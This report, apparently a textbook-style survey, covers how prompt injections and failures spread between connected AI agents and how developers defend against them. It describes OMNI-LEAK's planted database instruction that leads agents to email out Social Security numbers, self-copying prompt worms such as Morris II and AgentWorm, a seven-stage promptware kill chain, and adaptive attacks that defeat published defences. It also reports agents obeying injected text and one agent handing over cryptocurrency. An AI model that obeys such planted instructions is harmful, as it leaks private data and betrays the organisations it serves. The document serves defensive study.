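An intruder can move between systems by hand, for example by stealing a password from one computer and trying it on the next. Security engineers call this lateral movement. It differs from a cascade, which spreads without anyone choosing the next target. Systems can also fail together without a cascade because they share a supplier. If an outage at a cloud company stops a hospital's badge readers and its email, neither failure caused the other, so cutting the link between the two would not have prevented either.

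*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to study each computer on a network, work out an attack for it and install a new copy of itself. Because the program attacks each computer anew, this is closer to automated lateral movement than to a cascade.

### Three routes between systems

Failures spread between systems when one stores credentials for another. If the hospital's assistant stores a token for the maintenance firm's ticket portal, anyone who copies the token can use the portal. The firm can stop this by revoking the token.

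Failures also spread when one system's output becomes another's input, as with the false ticket. Revoking a credential is the wrong fix here, because the assistant was allowed to open tickets. The firm has to check what the ticket asks for, perhaps by phoning the security desk before opening a door.

Failures spread most slowly through shared memory or data, but they are hardest to clean up there. If an outsider's email has planted a false note in shared memory, deleting the email doesn't remove the note. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), a draft for the software security organisation OWASP, adds that agents may already have saved plans based on bad data, so correcting the data may not end the failure.

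### A simple model of spread

If each compromised system feeds m others and takes over each with probability q, it compromises an average of R = mq systems. Those systems compromise an average of R² more, the next round adds R³, and so on. The expected total, counting the first system, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1.

| Systems fed (m) | Chance of takeover (q) | R | Expected total |
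|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

R is the average number of systems that each compromised system infects. As R approaches 1 from below, the expected total number of compromised systems rises steeply, so a small reduction in R near that point can prevent a lot of damage. Above 1, the spread can continue indefinitely, but it can also die out by chance. If each system connects to five others (m = 5) and has a 30% chance of infecting each one (q = 0.3), the first system has a 17% chance of infecting none, and the spread eventually dies out about 32% of the time.

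The cascade model treats all systems as alike and all takeovers as independent. In practice, a mail server may send data to hundreds of systems and a door controller to none, so the harm depends heavily on where the failure starts. If several agents run on the same language model, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. The cascade model also leaves out clean-up and assumes that each takeover reaches a system that isn't already compromised, although connected systems often send data to each other in loops. Because it counts compromised systems rather than harm, it ranks the compromise of two calendars as worse than the compromise of one pharmacy's door lock.

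### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, an intruder used credentials stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company, to take data from customers of its AI chatbot, Drift. Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. The chatbot runs on companies' websites and typically connects to their Salesforce records, according to The Record. It reached customers' systems with OAuth tokens, which let one service use another without a person's password.

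Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, copied the customers' tokens and used them to take data through Drift's connections. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either GitHub or the Amazon systems. In its final summary, Mandiant added that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but it did not explain how the intruder got those tokens.

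Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data, then searched it for further credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

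Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift as compromised. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys, another kind of credential, had to revoke the keys themselves.

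The customers' systems failed because they accepted Drift's credentials, so this was a one-step cascade. The attack also involved lateral movement, because the intruder went through GitHub and Amazon to reach the tokens, and the customers failed together because they shared a supplier. In the model's terms, Drift was one system with an m in the hundreds. The search for more credentials could have started a second round, with data from a customer's Salesforce account used to access its Amazon account. Larsen and colleagues believe that harvesting credentials was the main aim, but they don't count later break-ins, so R for that round is unknown.

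### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested whether one injection could pass through a group of agents despite sensible access controls. The user sent requests to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a request into tasks and assigns them to specialist agents. One specialist queried a database and the other sent emails, and neither had information about the other.

The database had a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table with their Social Security numbers. The database agent could discover and read the private table only for privileged users, so an attacker without that access who asked for the numbers directly would get nothing.

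The attacker instead put instructions in a department name in the public table. Later, a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the Social Security numbers using that user's rights, and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator had the notification agent send them to the attacker. Naik and colleagues did not test how an attacker would get text into the table, but they suggest it could arrive in a customer complaint that software files automatically.

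Together, the agents had private data, text from an outsider, and a way to send data out, but no single agent had all three. A reviewer checking each agent separately could have approved them all.

Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one that relied on knowing the database's layout and one that didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of questions per leak, so a lower number means more frequent leaks.

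| Model | Layout known, 5 employees | Layout known, 20 | Layout known, 100 | Layout unknown, 5 employees | Layout unknown, 20 | Layout unknown, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 or 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 17 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |

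(The paper gives two different figures for one of the GPT-4.1 mini tests.)

Hiding the layout gave little protection, except that GPT-4.1 took two to three times as many questions to leak. The size of the database made no consistent difference. These results are averages over ten attacks, and a real attacker would use the best one. Against GPT-4.1 with the layout hidden, the most effective attack worked once in 10 to 17 questions.

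Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing by email, but it did leak data in another test, where the researchers removed the notification agent and had the attacker try to copy the numbers into the public table. When the attacker knew the layout, the model leaked once in 9 to 15 questions. Naik and colleagues guess that its training taught it to recognise phishing, which usually involves a suspicious email address.

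In a test that mixed models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction before passing it on, so Claude never received the suspicious original. With the roles reversed, the system leaked at most once in 84 questions. A strong orchestrator therefore gives little protection if weaker models read the material first.

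Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak per 500 questions could expose a 100-person company within five days. The calculation appears to assume that every employee has access to the private table and asks one relevant question a day. If only five people had access, a leak would take about 100 days. The models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may leak less often.

### Prompts that copy themselves

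A cascade can keep going if each victim passes on the attack itself. Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024, did this with AI email assistants. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), an email containing instructions sat in the recipient's mailbox until the assistant retrieved it for a later task. The instructions then made the assistant copy them into outgoing mail, where they could do the same to the next recipient's assistant. They could also make each assistant send out private data or spam.

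In later demonstrations, Prompt Infection (October 2024) spread between agents inside a single system, and AgentHopper (December 2025) spread between coding assistants through shared code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between different makers' agents without human action, through files the agents load automatically.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread on isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents often share group chats with people and other agents. The worm got an agent to write the attacker's instructions into a settings file that OpenClaw reads whenever it starts. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions entered the file, ran after a restart and then appeared in the agent's messages to others.

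The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with up to three attempts per trial. Success rates ranged from 40% with the model Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. On the first attempt, the rates for these two models were 22% and 62%. A malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace worked best, at 82% across all models, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links.

In a separate test of chains up to five agents long, add-ons spread through an average of 4.8 agents and direct messages through 3.0. Agents passed on add-ons unchanged but reworded the messages, which gradually became less authoritative. Rewording can also help an attacker, as it did in OMNI-LEAK by hiding the instruction.

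Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the instructions from spreading. With Kimi K2.5, the command ran in 48% of trials, but the agent passed the instructions on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that pass the instructions on without the command running.

To project the spread, Zhang and colleagues multiply the success rate by five contacts per agent, which is the same formula as R = mq. This gives an R of 4.2 for MiniMax M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi K2.5. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% would remain infected. But they assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it. An agent that communicates only with its owner can't infect other agents, no matter how vulnerable it is to the attack.

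### OWASP's category and the promptware account

Cascading failures are eighth on OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced that December in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Henderson and Nagpal's September 2025 draft defines them as a single error that passes from one AI agent to another and leads to compound failures. The error can be unintentional. In one of the draft's examples, a planning agent wrongly concludes that the finance department has approved mass refunds, and another agent pays out thousands of them.

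The final version describes how an initial defect is amplified into system-wide harm, according to SC Media. OWASP puts the injection that might start a cascade in a separate category, goal hijacking. The separation is useful because a company can limit the spread without knowing what will cause the next error.

Brodt and colleagues are concerned only with attacks. They use "promptware" for prompts designed to work like malware, and divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

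1. The attacker's text enters the context window.
2. It overcomes the model's refusals.
3. It gets the model to find out what the system can reach.
4. It lodges in memory or stored data, so that it survives the session.
5. It has the system fetch new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. It does the intended harm, such as stealing data.

Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed included more than five. Attacks spread to other systems in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This increase is better evidence of what attackers could do than of their current activity, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations.

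### Whether agents make cascades worse

Adversa AI, a security company, argues that errors in traditional software usually stay local, while agents pass them on faster than people can react. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP's ten risks "are not theoretical," but they name a specific case for only six, and cascading failures are not among them. The scenarios in Henderson and Nagpal's draft are hypothetical.

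Brodt and colleagues' list contains 11 cases of spread. In four, an agent used its own permissions to reach other programs or services. Three more went through shared code, a chain of tools or connected apps. Only the other four copied themselves or passed from agent to agent: Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT. All four appear to be researchers' demonstrations. Brodt and colleagues call a different case the first real financial loss. In that case, someone talked an AI agent into handing over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, and the attack did not spread.

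The Salesloft Drift breach did far more damage, but it was ordinary credential theft, and nothing in the investigators' account involves the chatbot's language model. At Meta, an agent's bad advice exposed data only after a person acted on it. During Anthropic's misconfigured test, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 did publish a malicious package that reached other systems, but attackers were spreading such packages long before agents existed.

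OMNI-LEAK provides a more direct test because Naik and colleagues also ran the database agent with and without an orchestrator, keeping the attacker's goal the same. Adding the orchestrator often increased the risk, but not for every model. When the attacker didn't know the layout, GPT-4.1 went from one leak every 167–250 questions to one every 42–63. Claude Sonnet 4 went from no leaks to one every 78–500 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly safer.

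Adversa AI understates the risk from traditional software, since Drift's tokens exposed hundreds of organisations without an AI model contributing to the breach. Still, agents probably make it easier for one system's output to corrupt another. A conventional program that expects a door number will reject a paragraph of instructions, whereas an agent will read the paragraph and may act on it. This raises q in the model, and agents may also raise m because they are more useful when connected to more systems.

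### Containing the spread

Tokens with narrow permissions limit what a thief can reach. The Drift Email tokens opened only the Google accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the rest of each company's mail was safe. A company can also restrict a token to certain network addresses. According to Clari/Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have blocked the intruder's connections through Tor, an anonymity network, but not requests sent through Drift's own servers.

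Expiry dates help less if the thief can renew the token. Drift's tokens included refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Henderson and Nagpal recommend credentials that work for a single action. In OMNI-LEAK, a credential limited to the public table would have been enough to answer the user's question but would not have let the database agent fetch the Social Security numbers.

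Isolation keeps a failure in one system from reaching the next. Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft had kept its main application separate from Drift, and found no sign that the intruder did more than look around in the main application. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which walls an agent off from the rest of the computer, stopped their worm completely. However, the controls that would break the cycle of infection were not turned on in any of the deployments they observed.

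Organisations can limit a cascade without isolating every link. If the links from a system have different chances of passing on a failure, R is the sum of those chances. Suppose the hospital's assistant feeds five systems, each with a 0.3 chance of takeover, so R is 1.5. The hospital then makes three of them accept only a door number and a fault code, which cuts each one's chance to 0.05. R falls to 0.75, and if the later systems have similar links, the expected total is four compromised systems.

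Circuit breakers automatically stop traffic between systems when it looks abnormal. The Drift thefts ran for 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. An hourly limit on how much data each token could export might have stopped much of the theft on the first day, although a patient intruder could have stayed below it.

Brodt and colleagues describe software that guards against worms by comparing what an agent reads with what it writes and blocking close copies. It acts only after the first agent has taken in the attack, and its operators must keep updating it as attackers change their methods. Exact matching would miss the reworded messages in the AgentWorm tests.

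Henderson and Nagpal also suggest having a second agent approve critical actions. If both agents run on the same model, text that fooled one may well fool the other, so a person or an ordinary program is a safer check. They recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent's memory so that staff can restore one from before the attack. Restarting the agent isn't enough. In each of 90 AgentWorm tests, the planted instructions were still in the settings file after five restarts.

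The hospital could pause the assistant's tickets to the maintenance firm after it sends three door-opening requests within an hour. If a storm jammed several doors, guards would then have to phone the firm. An attacker could also trigger the pause to delay real repairs. The first three false tickets would still get through, so the firm would still need to call the security desk before opening any door.

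## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injection

Worms, false tickets and leaked mailboxes can all result from a model following instructions in text it should have treated only as data. Developers try to prevent this by marking text that outsiders can write, training the model to resist injected instructions, and adding separate programs that screen its inputs and actions. None of these methods stops every attack, so their value depends on how often they fail and how hard the attacker tries.

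### Marking untrusted text

The simplest mark is a pair of labels. The hospital's application puts one label before the contractor's email and another after it, and uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat anything between them as information, not instructions. An attacker who guesses the closing label can write it into the email and make the text after it seem to come from another source, much as Tenable did with brackets in a log entry. The application can prevent this by choosing new random labels for each request.

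Other methods mark the whole text. The application might replace every space in the email with an unusual symbol, so that every word is marked as part of the email and an attacker has no closing label to forge. It could also encode the email, which the model must then decode. Encoded text looks very unlike a user's request, but weaker models misread it and give worse answers.

Marking doesn't require retraining the model, but the model still has to follow the operator's explanation of the mark, and it may not. In the experiment on synthetic logs, marking prevented only about a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

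### Training on conflicts and known attacks

Developers also train models to rank the sources of their instructions, using many conversations in which instructions from two sources conflict. In one, the system prompt forbids guards to change the rules, and a guard tries anyway. In another, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a different instruction. Training rewards the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. The training data also needs examples in which the lower-ranked instruction is harmless, such as a guard's request for the answer in Spanish, or the model may learn to refuse ordinary requests.

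Ranking sources helps only if the model correctly recognises each one. The role confusion experiments showed that models identify sources partly by style, which an attacker can imitate.

In adversarial training, the developer puts attacks that have already worked into practice tasks and trains the model to prefer the response that ignores them. The developer then attacks the new model and repeats the process with whatever succeeds. This requires a steady supply of new attacks, which developers can partly automate. OpenAI, for example, trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

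He and colleagues argue that this kind of training generalises poorly, because a model learns to resist the forms of attack in its training examples, such as a commanding tone, and attackers can use other forms. In one attack they describe, the planted text set out an invented procedure for new staff, which required somebody to collect the company's Slack messages and send them to an outside website for an audit. The text did not tell the agent to disregard its instructions, and it got past a published detector.

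### Screening inputs and outputs

A classifier scores how closely a piece of text resembles an injection, and the application blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Some classifiers check what the model is about to read, and others check the tool calls it requests.

Anthropic's agent products have a setting called "auto mode", in which one set of filters inspects tool results before the model acts on them and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get through. But requests that sound like routine office work may fool both, so the figure could be close to 10%.

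Checking tool calls has the advantage that the attacker's choice of words matters less than what the agent is about to do. AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues designed, takes this further by testing what caused each call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. AttriGuard runs the same step again with the same history, but with outside text rewritten so that it keeps its facts and loses its force as an instruction.
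3. If the agent proposes roughly the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise, it blocks the call as a probable result of injection.

Suppose a guard asks the agent why the loading-bay door is open. The agent would search the badge records with or without the contractor's email, so that call passes. It would ask for a door to be unlocked only because of the instructions in the email, so that call should disappear in the second run, without the email.

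### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers used to test most defences against a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack until it works, which is called an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search and human testers to adapt their attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The models they attacked are now old, but the result changed how developers test. Anthropic now warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

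He and colleagues later adapted the same method to agents that use tools. Their attacker knew the defence and the user's task, could watch the agent's responses, and had a large budget of attempts. Defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed 29.5% to 82.0% of the time. AttriGuard's failure rate rose from 0% against fixed attacks to 6.6% with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model. That is a large improvement over the other defences, but AttriGuard's designers ran the test, and another team might find better attacks. They also excluded attacks that affect only what the assistant writes, so AttriGuard doesn't address a false summary shown to a guard.

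### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, are unusually detailed. The table gives attack success rates with and without Anthropic's injection filters. "Screen control" means the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attacks | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
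|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control | 1 or 15 | Fixed, from public contests | 0.1% within 1 attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| 40 coding scenarios | 200 | Adapted to these scenarios using earlier Claude models | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| 14 screen-control scenarios | 200 | Adapted to these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
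| 110 browser scenarios | 10 | Fixed, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

These rows can't be ranked against each other. The second and third seem to show that screen control is much safer than coding, but within 15 attempts, the contest attacks in the first row succeeded 4.1% of the time in screen control and 0.3% in coding.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the first test using 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the companies' models ran with different safeguards.

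Gray Swan also built two versions of the attacking program for the coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and the newer one, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Both versions made 200 attempts per scenario on the same scenarios, so the low first figure mostly reflected a weak attacker. Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but resisted the newer one less well.

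Anthropic thinks the newer attacker has a much larger advantage than a real one would, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. But neither version could adapt to Fable 5.1 the way a patient attacker with access to it could, because Gray Swan trained both on earlier Claude models and then left them unchanged.

The browser result is encouraging, but 110 scenarios is a small sample. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successful attacks in 110 is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.7%.

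### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in August 2026. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, another related model. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

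TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's August percentages are shares of attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They also don't show how often an attacker would succeed within 15 or 200 attempts, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

The gap between direct and indirect attacks probably exists because indirect attacks are harder to handle. A model can ignore a user's attempt to change the operator's rules without doing its job any worse, but when the user asks about an email, the model has to read it and determine which parts to use.

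The security company PromptArmor has found at least one successful attack on Google's Gemini 4. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and the company says no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, other tests in which every attack on that model failed were too easy to reveal its weaknesses.

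All these tests probably miss attacks that build up over several sessions, for example by planting a note in an agent's memory for a later task. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for such attacks.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

A filter could stop every injection by blocking every email, so its detection rate is only useful alongside its false alarm rate. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 emails a day, one of which contains an injection. A filter that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten false alarms for each attack.

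If the filter removes flagged emails, the assistant misses some genuine repair notices. If a guard has to check them instead, the guard will soon expect every alarm to be false. The hospital could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but more injections would get through. Ordinary work emails are also hard to separate from attacks because they are full of instructions, such as a contractor's request to keep the loading bay locked until Thursday.

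Other defences slow the agent down or make it less capable. In tests reported by He and colleagues, AttriGuard reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by about 3% and doubled the text the model had to process. CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before reading any outside data, blocked every fixed attack in those tests, but it reduced success at ordinary tasks by about 20% and required about five times as much text.

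Filtering requests for misuse can make a system more vulnerable to prompt injection. When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. In the coding test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to that older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifiers had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the strongest attacks.

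The misuse classifiers also make Fable 5.1 less useful. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 5.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack in the coding test with the newer attacker ran on the fallback model, but eight of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test involved no fallback. The post incorrectly claims that all successful attacks in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

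### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
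| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that every hospital's assistant fails once in 100 attempts, or that one assistant in 100 always fails and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who tries 100 times against one hospital still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Differences of this kind between targets always make the formula overestimate the attacker's chance.

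In tests, repeated attacks succeeded much less often than they would have if attempts were independent. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time in a February 2026 screen-control test. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed, but the actual rate was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In Fable 5.1's coding test, the older attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts with the injection filters on. If those attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would have succeeded in 98% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 18 of 40, or 45%.

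The formula underestimates the chance of a successful attack when the attacker learns, because it assumes that the hundredth email is no better than the first. An attacker who can see the results will keep what works. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% with a better-trained attacker, which shows how much p can change. An attacker can practice on a copy of the same product and send the hospital only the finished email, so the hospital would have no earlier attempts to alert it.

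An attacker can also try many victims instead of one victim repeatedly. Anthropic points out that someone could send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the attack would succeed ten times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the inboxes use the same model, the attack is more likely to succeed either in none of them or in a great many.

### Whether a low rate is enough

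The argument for accepting these rates is that the tests are harder than real life. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Organisations also keep using email even though employees fall for fraudulent messages. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the worst result is an unnecessary maintenance ticket, the hospital loses very little.

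The argument against relying on these defenses is that an attacker can keep sending emails at almost no cost until one works, and stolen medical records can't be recovered. The average success rate across many attacks is a poor guide to how well the best one works, and detection helps only if somebody notices the failed attempts.

Each argument is right for some actions. A low attack success rate is good enough when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, and when failed attempts leave a record that somebody checks, but it isn't good enough for unlocking the pharmacy. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below 1%, the attack success rate would have to be about 0.001% per attempt. Confirming that would take roughly 300,000 independent attempts without a single success, and Anthropic's coding test made 8,000, in only 40 scenarios. The hospital could reasonably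 let a well-tested model read repair notices and open tickets, but the pharmacy door needs a control that works even when an injection succeeds.

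## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

To protect sensitive data even when a prompt injection succeeds, a control has to limit what the model can reach or use ordinary code to check the model's requests before they are carried out. It can't depend on the model noticing the injection. Designers have tried both approaches, and most of their designs make the agent less useful.

### The Rule of Two

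Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three powers an agent may have:

- A: it processes input that an outsider could have written.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of three powers in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but Meta's third power includes making changes, so the rule also covers an agent that can unlock a door but can't send data anywhere.

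Meta's example is an assistant that reads emails from strangers, has access to the user's inbox and sends replies. Its developers could restrict one of these abilities by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, withholding private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Some tasks need all three. Suppose a guard asks the hospital's assistant to read a contractor's email about a repair visit, check the badge log to see whether the contractor has arrived, and unlock the loading bay if so. Splitting the work into two sessions helps only if nothing the contractor wrote reaches the second session, and a summary of the email would carry it over. To follow the rule, the hospital must therefore rely on human approval, and the door's security depends on how carefully the guard reads the approval request.

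Meta accepts that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background jobs with nobody present to approve their actions. It also warns that users may confirm warnings without thinking, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

The rule depends heavily on the word "sensitive". An agent that reads mail from strangers and files maintenance tickets has two powers if the ticket system isn't sensitive and three if it is. A false ticket could send a locksmith to the wrong door, so the hospital should treat the ticket system as sensitive. The rule is a good quick check for a design meeting, but it doesn't settle whether a system like this one is sensitive.

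### CaMeL's planner and reader

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One has the tools and never reads outside text, and the other reads outside text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to this arrangement. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, describes how CaMeL works:

1. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call and where each result goes.
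2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which extracts the fact.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with labels recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

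An injected email can still fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong value and can't add a step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example where the second model takes a recipient's address from an email. The injection can't change the message's subject or body, and the address keeps its untrusted label wherever the program uses it.

Separating the models isn't enough without the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare the design with and without them. Without labels, an injection can make the second model quote private notes in a reply, which the program then sends as planned. With CaMeL's labels, the policy blocks the message whatever the second model writes. Data can still leak if the attacker can see the contents of the refused request, so a refusal notice that outsiders can read should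 name only the tool.

### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner proceed step by step and look at outside text when it has to, at a price. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the software derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if x and y both are, and its permitted readers are

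readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A model's output takes the combined labels of everything in its context window, because the software can't determine which parts influenced it. For example, if guards and managers may read one file, and managers and personnel officers may read another, only managers may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

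FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, and the trusted-action rule then blocks consequential calls.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from outside text. If a user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the plan depends on whether the email proposes one. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, which gives the email's sender one bit of influence over the plan, and the operator may accept that. The answer can't carry hidden instructions, but a false yes could still add an unwanted meeting to the user's calendar.

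### A badge record that stays in the hospital

An attacker takes over a lock contractor's account and sends an email asking who used the pharmacy door last night, adding that the security manager has approved the request. A guard tells an assistant built this way that the contractor has emailed a question about a door, and asks it to find the answer in the badge log and reply.

| Step | Result | Trusted? | Who may read it |
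|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email | The email | No | Contractor, facilities office, guards |
| Extract the door and period | Pharmacy, last night | No | Contractor, facilities office, guards |
| Search the badge log | Four names with times | No | Guards |
| Draft a reply | A sentence listing the names | No | Guards |
| Send it to the contractor | Blocked | | |

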